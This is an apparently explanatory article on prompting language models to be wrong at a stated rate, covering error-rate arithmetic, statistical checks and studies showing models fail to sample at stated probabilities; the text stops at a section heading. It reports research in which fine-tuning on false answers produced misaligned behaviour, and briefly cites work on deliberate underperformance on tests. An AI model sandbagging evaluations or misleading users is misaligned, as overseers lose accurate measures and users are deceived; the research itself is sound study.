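# Asking a language model to be wrong at a stated rate

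## What does it mean to be wrong at a stated rate?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text how to produce more. Users mostly want correct answers from them, but some want a known proportion of wrong ones. A teacher might want to practise on a simulated pupil with gaps in its knowledge, or a programmer might need flawed answers to test a grading tool. The obvious method is to ask for the errors, for example by giving the model 100 quiz questions and adding the line "get 20% wrong".

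The 20% is an error rate, meaning the share of a set of answers that are wrong, so a single answer cannot show whether the model has followed the instruction. If the user asks for the capital of Australia, either Canberra or Sydney would fit a set of 100 answers with 20 mistakes. "Get 20% wrong" is therefore a statistical instruction, one about how often something should happen over many answers. The model can follow or break it only over the whole set. Most requests, such as "Answer in French" or a role like "answer as a ten-year-old pupil would", apply to every reply.

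### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A procedure called the decoder then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example with four candidate tokens, whose scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The decoder can always take the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, one for each token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities.

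A setting called temperature changes the probability of each token before the decoder picks one. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability from 64% to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%. At temperatures close to zero, the decoder picks that token almost every time.

A language model's output already depends partly on chance, so it would be wrong 20% of the time if the right answer had 80% of the probability and wrong answers had the rest. Ordinary training does not produce that split. The first stage, pretraining, rewards a model for predicting the text in its training data, and a high probability there means, in Aboulalaâ's words, "typical, not correct". (A trained model may still hold information about correctness, which is a question for experiments.) Raising the temperature does not help much either, since it moves probability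 towards every alternative at once, including harmless changes of wording. For the model to comply, the instruction "get 20% wrong" must itself shift the probabilities by the right amount.

A model acts on such words because of instruction tuning, the training after pretraining that makes it follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. The researchers had human labelers compare the model's outputs, then used those comparisons to train GPT-3 further with rewards. The tuned models followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably than GPT-3 had.

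The method suggests why a rate may be an awkward constraint. Feedback on single replies carries no direct information about how often something happens across them. A labeler can check whether one reply is in French or within 50 words, but a labeler comparing two replies to one quiz question cannot see a 20% error rate and has little reason to prefer the wrong reply. The paper did not test this explanation, and later training methods may differ.

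The result also depends on whether the user asks the questions in separate calls or together. In separate calls, the model answers each of the 100 questions with no record of its answers to the other 99. In one long conversation, or a single reply with 100 answers, its earlier answers are part of the text it continues. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran each of their random-number tasks both ways because the two methods can fail differently. With separate calls and a fixed prompt, every number is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so if that distribution is off target, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the error. In a single reply, the model can compensate for the numbers it has already written, but deviations can also accumulate as the output gets longer.

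### The arithmetic of a target

Three quantities determine the error rate the user gets. The base error rate, e0, is the share of answers that are wrong when the model tries to be right. The deliberate error rate, e1, is the share that are wrong when the model tries to be wrong. ("Tries" refers only to the kind of answer the model is aiming to produce, not to an inner life.) The deliberate share, q, is the share of questions on which the model tries to be wrong.

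*Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that e1 is 100%, even though mistakes look easy to make. In a pilot on 20 questions, models had to produce a wrong answer containing a particular type of error, and with the plainest prompt they scored 37 to 45 percentage points below the ceiling. These figures understate how well the models can be wrong on request, because a wrong answer with a different type of error also counted as a failure.

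Now take N questions. The model sets out to miss qN of them, and a share e1 of those answers really are wrong. It makes an honest attempt at the other (1 − q)N, and a share e0 of those are wrong anyway. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the achieved error rate, E:

E = q·e1 + (1 − q)·e0

The user wants E to equal a target rate, t. Solving for q gives the deliberate share that the model needs:

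q = (t − e0) / (e1 − e0)

Suppose a model gets 8% of the quiz wrong when it tries to be right and 95% wrong when it tries to be wrong. For a target of 20%, the share of answers it should try to get wrong is q = (20 − 8) / (95 − 8), or about 14%. In a quiz of 100 questions, about 13 of those 14 answers will be wrong, and the model will get about 7 of the other 86 wrong by mistake, for a total of 20.

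The natural way to follow an instruction to be wrong 20% of the time is to err on purpose on 20 of every 100 questions. A model that does this gets 19 of those 20 wrong, makes 6.4 ordinary mistakes on the other 80, and ends near 25%, about 5 points above the target. The overshoot grows with the base error rate, as the following figures show for a target of 20% and a deliberate error rate of 95%.

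| Base error rate (e0) | Deliberate share needed (q) | Error rate if the model errs on purpose on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| 8% | 13.8% | 25.4% |
| 16.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 41.9% | none exists | 52.5% |

The last two base rates were measured in real models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports how 38 models did on problems from a graduate economics exam. On the unaltered versions, the strongest model answered 83.4% correctly and the median model 58.1%, so their base error rates were 16.6% and 41.9%. The median model cannot meet a stated error rate of 20% on these problems, because it cannot answer 80% of them correctly.

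This limit is general because E is a weighted average of e0 and e1. As long as e1 is larger, E cannot fall below e0 or rise above e1, whatever the value of q. To hit a target below the base error rate, the model would need knowledge it lacks. Similarly, a model with an e1 of 95% cannot give wrong answers 99% of the time.

The formula is familiar in epidemiology. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are ill. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the correction with the same algebra, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. In both cases the analyst observes a share that includes errors and calculates the true share from it.

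A tester can do the same with a model that has missed its target. If separate runs have put e0 at 8% and e1 at 95%, and a large set of answers to "get 20% wrong" comes out 25% wrong, then q was (25 − 8) / (95 − 8), or 19.5%. That would suggest the model tried to answer about a fifth of the questions wrongly and didn't allow for its ordinary mistakes. The calculation fails when e1 equals e0, because it then divides by zero. In that case the model makes as many errors when it tries to be right as when it tries to be wrong, so changing q doesn't change the error rate.

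All of this assumes that the questions the model chooses to miss are no harder than the rest. Difficulty can vary widely. In *Wrong and More Confident*, accuracy on single problems ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%. If the 8% in the quiz example consists of eight questions that the model always gets wrong, the total error rate depends on which questions it picks for its 14 deliberate errors. If it picks all eight, more than half of its deliberate errors are on questions it would have missed anyway, and the total is about 13%. If it picks only questions it can answer, the eight add to the deliberate errors, and the total is about 21%.

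### Telling compliance from luck

If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the number of errors in a set of 100 will vary around 20, just as the number of heads varies between runs of coin tosses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for answers that are either right or wrong as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the measured share and n is the number of answers. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With s at 0.2 and n at 100, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the interval runs from roughly 12 errors to 28. A count in that range is consistent with a true error rate of 20%.

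A model can also miss the stated rate and still fall within this range. The model that errs on purpose on 20% of the questions, and so has a true error rate of 25.4%, would make between 12 and 28 errors about three times in four. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 answers, and even then the test would detect that model only a little more than half the time. With 1,000 answers, the test would almost always detect it.

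Those answers have to be independent. Miller warns against treating five answers to each of 50 questions as 250 independent answers. Related questions, such as several about one passage, cause a similar problem. In one reading test, he found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. Testers also should not read much into a change between two runs. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, points out that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models. With 100 answers per run, two runs of a perfectly compliant model can easily be 10 points apart.

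A count can also match the stated rate too closely. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, exactly 20 errors in 100 turns up about one time in ten, and five fresh batches in a row with exactly 20 would happen about once in 100,000 tries. A model that produces such a run is keeping to a quota, for instance by missing every fifth question. This requires a shared conversation, since a model in separate calls has no running total to track. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, saw something close to it when they asked for ten choices in one reply, each to be "1" with a probability of 15%. Independent choices would give three or more 1s in about 18% of such replies, but the counts usually clustered heavily around a single 1.

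A narrow spread in the number of errors can have causes other than a quota. If a tester repeats one fixed quiz, and eight of the errors are on questions the model always gets wrong, those eight do not vary between runs. The total will then mostly stay between 14 and 26 even if the model makes its other errors purely at random. A decoder that always takes the most probable token may also return the same answers each time. Using new questions in every batch rules out both explanations.

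Whether a quota is a fault depends on what the user wants. A teacher who wants one worksheet with 20 mistakes should prefer a quota, but someone simulating an unreliable source should not, because a reader could then use the 80 answers already given to help predict whether the next one is true.

### What the model would have to be able to do

The request looks like one instruction, but it calls on several abilities, and a shortfall in any of them moves the result.

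The model has to choose which questions to answer wrongly. In one conversation it can keep count, but in separate calls it has to decide on each question without seeing the others, and still make deliberate errors on about 14 in 100. Current models are poor at acting on stated odds. The choice also must not favour hard or easy questions, or the formula no longer gives the right share.

Once the model has picked a question to get wrong, it must deliberately give a false answer. A refusal or a correct answer with an apology would not count. Instruction tuning may make this harder, since the InstructGPT paper names honesty among its aims and counts misleading the user as dishonest.

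How reliably a model can be wrong on purpose depends on how often it knows the right answer. On true-or-false questions, a model can err deliberately by reversing its best guess. On the 8% of questions where that guess is mistaken, the reversal gives the right answer, so e1 is 92%. With four options, the model can pick at random among the three it believes are wrong. When its best guess is mistaken, it then picks the right answer only a third of the time, so e1 rises to about 97%.

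Finally, the model needs an accurate estimate of its base error rate on the questions at hand before anyone has marked them. If the model in the example estimated that rate at 0%, it would spoil 21% of its answers and get about 26% wrong. If it estimated 15% instead of 8%, it would spoil only 6% and get about 13% wrong.

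## What happens when a model is told to be wrong?

The simplest request of this kind is "answer every question wrongly". The target rate is 100%, so the model doesn't have to choose which questions to miss, act randomly or keep count of its errors. The share of its answers that are wrong is the deliberate error rate, e1. Any shortfall from 100% therefore comes from the difficulty of being wrong.

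Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) needed many false answers for an experiment in *Knowingly Wrong*, so they asked a model for them. Their instruction for trivia questions said that the model's standing task was to give an incorrect answer and that a true answer would count as a failure. A second model, GPT-4o, then sorted each reply into one of four outcomes, using a screen from earlier work. If asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, the model might refuse to answer, name Paris despite the instruction, name London but say it is joking or hint at the truth more subtly, or name London plainly and confidently. The researchers kept only replies of the last kind.

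The paper does not report how often each outcome occurred, so it gives no value for e1. It does show that e1 depends on how a tester counts. Suppose 100 replies include 5 refusals, 5 correct answers, 10 wrong answers that reveal the error is deliberate, and 80 plain wrong answers. A tester who excludes the refusals finds 90 wrong answers out of 95, or about 95%. A teacher who needs 100 convincing mistakes can use only the 80 plain wrong answers, which makes the rate 80%.

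The instruction's wording suggests which failures the researchers expected. It bans disclaimers, hedges and the words "mistake", "error", "wrong" and "correction", and it tells the model not to state the correct answer anywhere or correct the mistake at the end. It also explains how to make mistakes, such as by confusing two related items or shifting a date slightly. *PS²* (2026), which presents a method for simulating students of different proficiency, uses similar prompts that tell the model to identify a likely error first, then write the incorrect solution without justifying the mistake. A prompt that only says "answer wrongly" has none of these safeguards and may well do worse.

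Telling a model to be wrong also doesn't specify how wrong its answers should be. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had the model rewrite each false answer three times, making it worse each time, and used another model to rate the results from 1 to 10. One maths problem asks for 90% of 120, which is 108. The mildest wrong answer sets up the multiplication correctly but gives 110, while a worse one uses 360 instead of 120 and gets 324. Wrong locations for the Eiffel Tower range from Madrid to "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". An error rate counts all of these equally, so a user who wants believable mistakes has to specify more than a rate.

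### Training a model on answers it rejects

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the false answers to study fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. They collected answers in maths, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, on each level separately, with correct answers as a control. Before training, they removed the instruction to be wrong, so the examples looked like ordinary questions with false answers.

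They tested the trained models on unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behaviour the training data did not ask for. In maths, 4% of answers were misaligned after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst. General capability hardly changed. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned the training answers a lower probability. The correlations were stronger than 0.8 on one set of test questions and stronger than 0.7 on another, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

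On new questions, the fine-tuned models wrote free-text answers that were about as wrong as the ones they had been trained on. But when the researchers offered six options, the correct answer and one false answer from each level, the models still gave the correct one the most probability, so they had not simply lost the right answers. By contrast, a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, became worse at telling the training answers from true ones as the training answers got more wrong. The researchers call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment, though their evidence for the cause is mostly correlational.

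A second experiment changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts that the original model held firmly. For each fact, the researchers built two sets of false training data. In one, the instruction was to answer questions on a single topic incorrectly, for example by claiming that Remain had won the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum, and to answer everything else truthfully. In the other, the instruction described a coherent world in which the false claim was true. Both kinds of training produced models that asserted the falsehood, but describing a false world led to less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained with the direct instruction, misalignment was higher when a probe still clearly ranked the true statement above the false one. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions, excluding a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern.

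These findings cover one fine-tuning method and two model families, Qwen and Gemma, and the researchers did not test models that reason step by step before answering. The findings also concern training, and a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the study gives no reason to think that asking for a few wrong quiz answers does lasting damage. It is more a warning for anyone who plans to build an error-prone model by training it on mistakes. Content filters flagged at most about 2% of any false-fact dataset. On the two facts for which the researchers measured instruction-following, the models trained on falsehoods followed instructions less reliably than their controls, by about five to eight percentage points, which would be a drawback in a model that has to obey a stated error rate.

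### What developers' rules allow

Training a model to be honest might cause some of the refusals and give-away hints, which raises the question of whether developers want their models to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they intend their models to behave.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Do not lie" among the user-level rules in the February 2025 version. OpenAI has revised the document several times since, but if the rule is still user-level, a user who asks for wrong answers overrides a default, and a model that complies breaks no rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the 18 August 2026 update clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. That concerns users who are mistaken, and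 the notes mention no change for users who knowingly ask for a falsehood.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and say the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic distinguishes sincere claims from "performative assertions". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, gives playing devil's advocate and playing a character as examples of performative assertions. A wrong answer that the user has asked for seems to be one too, because nobody in the conversation takes it for the model's real view.

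When a model is asked to get 20% of its answers wrong, the request still makes the whole set a performance, but most of the individual answers look exactly like sincere ones. The user knows that some are false but can't tell which to believe, whereas they could discount every answer if all were false. Someone who later finds the answers on a worksheet may not know that any are false. A model trained to avoid misleading people could reasonably add a key at the end marking the wrong ones, which would suit some uses but defeat the purpose of others.

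The same distinction suggests another reading of the fine-tuning results. Without the instruction to be wrong, the training data show a model stating falsehoods to people who asked ordinary questions, rather than performing for whoever gave the instruction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test whether keeping an explicit request for errors in the data would have prevented the misalignment. They suggest trying a related technique, inoculation prompting, which has reduced misalignment from harmful datasets.

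### How often the answer is really wrong

Estimating e1 requires marked answers, because published rules only describe what a model should do. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* supplies some, although it asked for specific types of error rather than just any wrong answer. Its plainest prompt gave the model a question, definitions of five types of student error, eight worked examples and the type to produce, but not the correct answer. A response had to commit to an answer and be wrong in the requested way. The overall shortfall was 37 to 45 points, but results differed greatly between types, as these success rates for the plain prompt show.

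| Requested error | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in arithmetic or copying | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Missing knowledge | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Misconception | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong method | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Failure to see how the parts of a problem fit together | 55% | 50% | 35% |

Models scored worst when asked to imitate missing knowledge, largely because of how the responses were scored. They often imitated a student who lacked knowledge by writing phrases such as "I'm not sure", and an automatic rule counted any such phrase as a refusal, even if a definite answer followed. Across all nine versions of the set-up, the rule flagged 424 responses, all aimed at missing knowledge. The human rater had already judged that 376 of them made the intended kind of error.

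The failures to produce a mistake about how a problem's parts fit together are harder to explain away, because the rule flagged none of them. In those cases the model either made a different mistake or got the answer right. The model can answer correctly even when asked for a mistake. When the researchers requested a careless slip on "Fifteen more than a quarter of a number is 27", one response worked through the algebra and correctly gave 48.

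Supplying the correct answer raised the overall success rate by only 7 points for o3 and 5 for GPT-5-mini, and lowered it by 1 for GPT-5. The researchers then added a second step, in which a model checked each draft and sent rejected ones back with comments. This brought the success rate to between 66% and 71%.

The relevant figure for e1 is the number of responses that were wrong in any way. The paper describes targeted errors as much harder to produce than arbitrary wrong answers, but none of its nine conditions asked for an arbitrary wrong answer, and its labels do not separate correct responses from mistakes of the wrong type. Its released data allow a rough lower bound. Of 1,800 responses by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini across all conditions, the rater judged 1,456, or 81%, to be wrong and of the requested type, including those that the refusal rule later excluded. The other 344 were either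 correct or wrong in some other way, so the share of wrong answers is between 81% and 100%.

That range makes only a small difference when the target is low. If the model in the earlier quiz example tries to get 14 questions in 100 wrong, it gets about 21% wrong overall with an e1 of 100% and about 18% with an e1 of 81%. The range matters more for high targets, since the model's error rate can't exceed e1.

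The bound rests on a small study. It used the first 20 questions in the researchers' list and three set-ups built on OpenAI models. One of the researchers rated every response, knowing which error it was supposed to contain. Redrawing the 20 questions at random gives GPT-5 success rates from 54% to 71% with the plain prompt. The bound also pools conditions in which the model had the correct answer or a checker to help it, so a user with a plain prompt may get less. Newer models may do better. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and planned to remove o3 in August, according to its notes.

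### Requested and achieved rates

A researcher could easily test instructions like "get 20% wrong" directly by requesting several error rates, marking the answers and comparing the actual rates with the requested ones. None of the studies above did this, and the nearest recent test uses a somewhat different request.

*Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) gave models a list of mathematical skills, each marked as retained or forgotten. The models were supposed to answer correctly on the retained skills and incorrectly on the forgotten ones, which amounts to error rates of 0% and 100%. All the models did well when they played a perfect student, so the test mostly measured whether they could be wrong on the forgotten skills.

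The paper reports the difference between requested and achieved accuracy as a root-mean-square error. For each skill, it squares the difference between the requested accuracy (1 or 0) and the achieved accuracy, then averages the squares and takes the square root. A perfect match scores 0, and a model that got half the answers right on every skill would score 0.5 for any requested profile.

| Prompt | Gap between requested and achieved accuracy |
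|---|---|
| Instructions only, or examples only | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Instructions and examples, Grade 4 | 0.08 |
| Instructions and examples, Grade 5 | 0.12 |

With instructions alone, the models came no closer to the requested profile than a crude guess would. Adding examples brought them much closer. If the remaining gap were spread evenly over the skills, the models would have been wrong on forgotten skills about 92% of the time in Grade 4 and 88% in Grade 5. Both figures are within the range the taxonomy data allow. They would be somewhat lower if most of the gap were on the forgotten skills, which is plausible given how well the models did as perfect students.

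Other simulated students also make too few errors. In *HACHIMI-II* (2026), the comparison methods made no mistake on 82% to 93% of the turns where real learners had made one, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) found that both prompted and fine-tuned simulators overestimated how often students are correct. Neither paper asked for a numerical error rate. A more encouraging result came from 2024 work on deliberate underperformance, which found that prompts could move models of that time towards chosen test scores.

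The skill profile also determines which questions the model should get wrong, because the user has already marked the skills it should get wrong, whereas a model told to "get 20% wrong" has to choose the questions itself.

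## Can a model pick an option at a stated frequency?

To get 20% of a quiz wrong when each question is asked in a separate call, a model has to choose between an honest attempt and a deliberate error each time, and choose the error at the right frequency. Several research groups have studied this kind of choice in tasks without right or wrong answers. In the simplest version, the prompt asks the model to output "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. The researchers repeat the prompt in many separate calls and count the 1s. If the model follows the instruction, the share of 1s is close to p for every value of p.

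### A step where there should be a slope

Yang and Zhang made 100 separate calls for each value they tried of p, the target rate of "1" answers. With p at 45%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned "1" twice. The standard error for 100 calls is about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 43-point shortfall. Gemini almost never returned "1" when p was below 50% and almost always did when p was above 50%. Seven other models showed the same pattern. Raising Gemini's temperature from the default of 1 to the maximum of 2 had essentially no effect.

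The stated odds even overrode strong habits. When the prompt gave "sun" and "moon" equal odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" about 98% of the time. When the researchers lowered the odds of "sun" to 49%, the model never chose it. In all 11 word pairs they tested this way, the word given 49% odds never appeared.

A model that always outputs the more likely option would behave like this, but not every result fits that rule. In a test with three options, Yang and Zhang assigned 50% to "0", 40% to "1" and 10% to "2". The share of answers that were "0", the most likely option, ranged from 0% to 100% across five models. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a more extreme exception in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, which gave "heads" a probability of 67.8% for a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. Someone who wants a low error rate would therefore get no deliberate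 errors from a model with a step, but might get far too many from one like the small Qwen model.

Yang and Zhang also tried problems where the models had to work out the odds themselves. In one, a fragment of genetic sequence matched two genes, A and B, equally well. Earlier fragments had matched A 1,000 times and B 1,500 times, and the final tally was supposed to reflect the genes' true activity. All five models correctly reasoned that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then chose B nearly every time.

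Games against an opponent gave messier results. In a version of matching pennies where the best strategy is to play heads 40% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 still produced a step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 produced curves that were neither a step nor correct. When the researchers presented a similar game as a contest between two companies, the models mostly tried to guess the rival's next move, and their choices had little relation to the correct probabilities.

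### Describing the odds without following them

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) examined this gap between stating the odds and acting on them. Its main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 200 separate calls per target. Asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model returned A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it returned B in all 200. The model used the percentages only to pick the likelier option, which it then gave every time.

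Another prompt asked for a 1 half the time, a 5 half the time, and never a 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o followed the ban on 2, 3 and 4, which applies to every reply. But it also never returned a 5, so it missed the even split, which applies only across many replies.

Jang and colleagues used total variation distance to compare targets of different shapes. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between each option's requested and observed shares. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means that the two distributions have no options in common. If a 70/30 request produces 100/0, both differences are 0.3, so the distance is 0.3.

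Over five targets with two to five options each, GPT-4o's average distance from the target was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. The researchers also asked it to describe the distribution, either by listing 20 example draws in one reply or by writing the probabilities for a program to sample from. Both methods reduced the average distance to 0.03.

The prompt already contained the target, so writing down the probabilities was little more than copying, which makes that contrast less striking. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, and the model had to supply the percentages itself. Its estimates differed from the real results by an average distance of 0.22. When it instead answered as 100 simulated respondents, one call each, the distance was 0.46. The researchers also repeated 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, and 57 of those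 combinations produced the same answer every time.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) had already concluded in *Do LLMs Play Dice?* that GPT-4-generation models understood probability distributions but struggled to sample from them. Small models may fail at both. The Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues tested usually identified the distribution's type and parameters correctly, but the probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its draws, with a median distance of 0.71.

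An obvious fix is to have the model pick a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o applied this rule correctly every time, but every number it picked was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. If the rule had been "make an error if the number is below 0.2", the same numbers would have produced no errors. On two of the targets with five options, the model's answer usually did not match the number it had just written.

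Models also have trouble picking numbers at random when they have no procedure to follow. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o returned 7 in 97% of calls. For 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

The decoder supplies the randomness, so the model only has to give its tokens the right scores, also known as logits. Suppose the score for A exceeds the score for B by a gap g. At temperature T, the odds of A against B are:

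P(A) / P(B) = e^(g/T)

Researchers measure the gap in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. At a temperature of 1, each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A 70/30 split has odds of 7 to 3, so the gap should be ln(7/3), or about 0.85 nats.

Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats in GPT-4o on this target. That puts the odds against B at about 2.5 million to 1, so 200 calls would almost certainly produce no B. Without any instruction about the odds, the gap was only 6.5 nats, so asking for a mixture made the model more one-sided.

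Rearranging the formula gives the temperature that would restore the 70/30 split:

T = g / ln(7/3)

For a gap of 14 nats, T is 14 / 0.85, or about 16.5. For the measured gap of 14.75 nats, it is about 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which the measured gap still gives odds of about 1,600 to 1.

A temperature of 17 would be useless even if the interface allowed it, because temperature affects every token in the vocabulary. A token that scored 34 nats below A would still be about 14% as likely as A, and with tens of thousands of tokens sharing the probability, most replies would be neither A nor B. The right temperature also depends on the target. For a target with five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, Jang and colleagues put it at 56 or more.

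In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature as high as 10 for other sampling tasks. The draws still failed the statistical tests, and many replies no longer followed the requested format.

Temperature also cannot change which of two options is more likely. If a model gives heads a probability of 67.8% when the target is 0.5%, a very high temperature brings heads down towards 50% but not below it. Arabi and colleagues chose the best temperature separately for each of 100 targets, using knowledge of the right answer that an ordinary user would not have. This removed only 19% of the small model's error.

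### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning usually makes a model worse at following stated odds. Tuning relies on feedback about single replies, so one might expect no improvement rather than a decline. Jang and colleagues compared three open models before and after tuning, with 200 calls for each of five targets. The table gives the average distance over all five targets, then the distance for the 70/30 target alone.

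| Model | All targets, before tuning | All targets, after tuning | 70/30, before tuning | 70/30, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The untuned models were also unreliable samplers, and all three missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin. Among the tuned models, Llama was an exception because it matched the 70/30 target almost exactly. That may be a coincidence, since the same model was 0.41 from the target on a fair coin, with one side coming up about 91% of the time.

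A weakness of this comparison is that the models got different prompts. The researchers showed the untuned models three worked examples first, because those models don't reliably follow bare instructions, but showed the tuned models none. To rule out the prompt as the cause, they kept it the same and added increasing portions of the weight changes from tuning to each untuned model. As the portion rose from zero to 100%, the average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.46 for Qwen2.5 and, using the weights from the first stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.32 for OLMo-2. Adding 125% of the changes made both models even worse.

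OLMo-2's developers have released a copy of the model from each stage of its training, so researchers can see where the damage builds up.

| OLMo-2 after each stage | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 0.32 |
| Training on preferences between replies | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.44 |

Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures cannot show how much harm a stage would do by itself. Extra training in general does not seem to be the cause. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was pretrained further on a large amount of text and code, scored 0.17, slightly better than the 0.20 of the model it started from.

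Other groups have found the same pattern. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 random whole numbers from 0 to 10 from each of several versions of Llama 3.1. The untuned model came much closer to an even spread than four tuned versions, which returned 7 far too often. The versions with 70 billion parameters did worse on this task than those with 8 billion. Gu, De and colleagues looked directly at the probabilities that models assign when asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The tuned Qwen3-8B put 66% on its most likely digit, while the untuned version put at most 14% on any digit.

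Jang and colleagues suggest that models miss stated frequencies because, when training rewards each answer separately, the best policy is to repeat the answer with the highest reward. That policy works for a quiz but not for simulating coin flips, where the answers need to vary. The problem may therefore lie in the training rather than in a fixed limit of language models. Arabi and colleagues trained their small model with rewards for outcomes that had come up too rarely, and its probability of heads on the coin meant to land heads 0.5% of the time fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. Prompting methods such as String Seed of Thought also aim to narrow the gap between stated and actual frequencies.

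### Results from newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, but Jang and colleagues repeated some of their tests on five others. The first column of figures shows how often each model gave its more common answer on the 70/30 target. The second, from a separate set of runs, shows the average distance over five targets.

| Model | More common answer on 70/30 | Average distance, one answer per call |
|---|---|---|
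| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 came closest by a clear margin. With 200 calls, a perfect sampler would usually land between 64% and 76%, so GPT-5.4's 77% is just outside that range. In the separate runs, its distance on the 70/30 target was 0.13, which would mean it gave the more common answer 83% of the time if it again gave that answer too often. It did worse on targets with five options. On the 70/30 target, though, it gave the rarer answer in roughly a fifth of calls, while GPT-4o never gave it.

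Recent models have done worse in broader tests. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed on all 15. But the pass mark was strict. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, a model had to land within about 4 points of 70%, so a model at 77% would fail, as would one at 100%. The pass rate shows that models rarely hit a target precisely, but it is a poor measure of how far off they are.

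Gu, De and colleagues found that Google's models can miss a stated frequency by a wide margin. They had the models play a security guard who inspects one of four servers, A to D, on each call. They explained in the prompt that each server should have an equal chance, so that an attacker could not exploit the pattern. In 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never inspected A or D. An attacker who noticed this would succeed more than 99% of the time, compared with 75% against a guard who chose each server with equal probability. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also easy to exploit.

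Most of these models now have successors, so the results may not hold for the newest models. The results do show that general ability is a poor predictor of this skill, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is far stronger than GPT-4o and still never picked half of its options.

### Several choices in one reply

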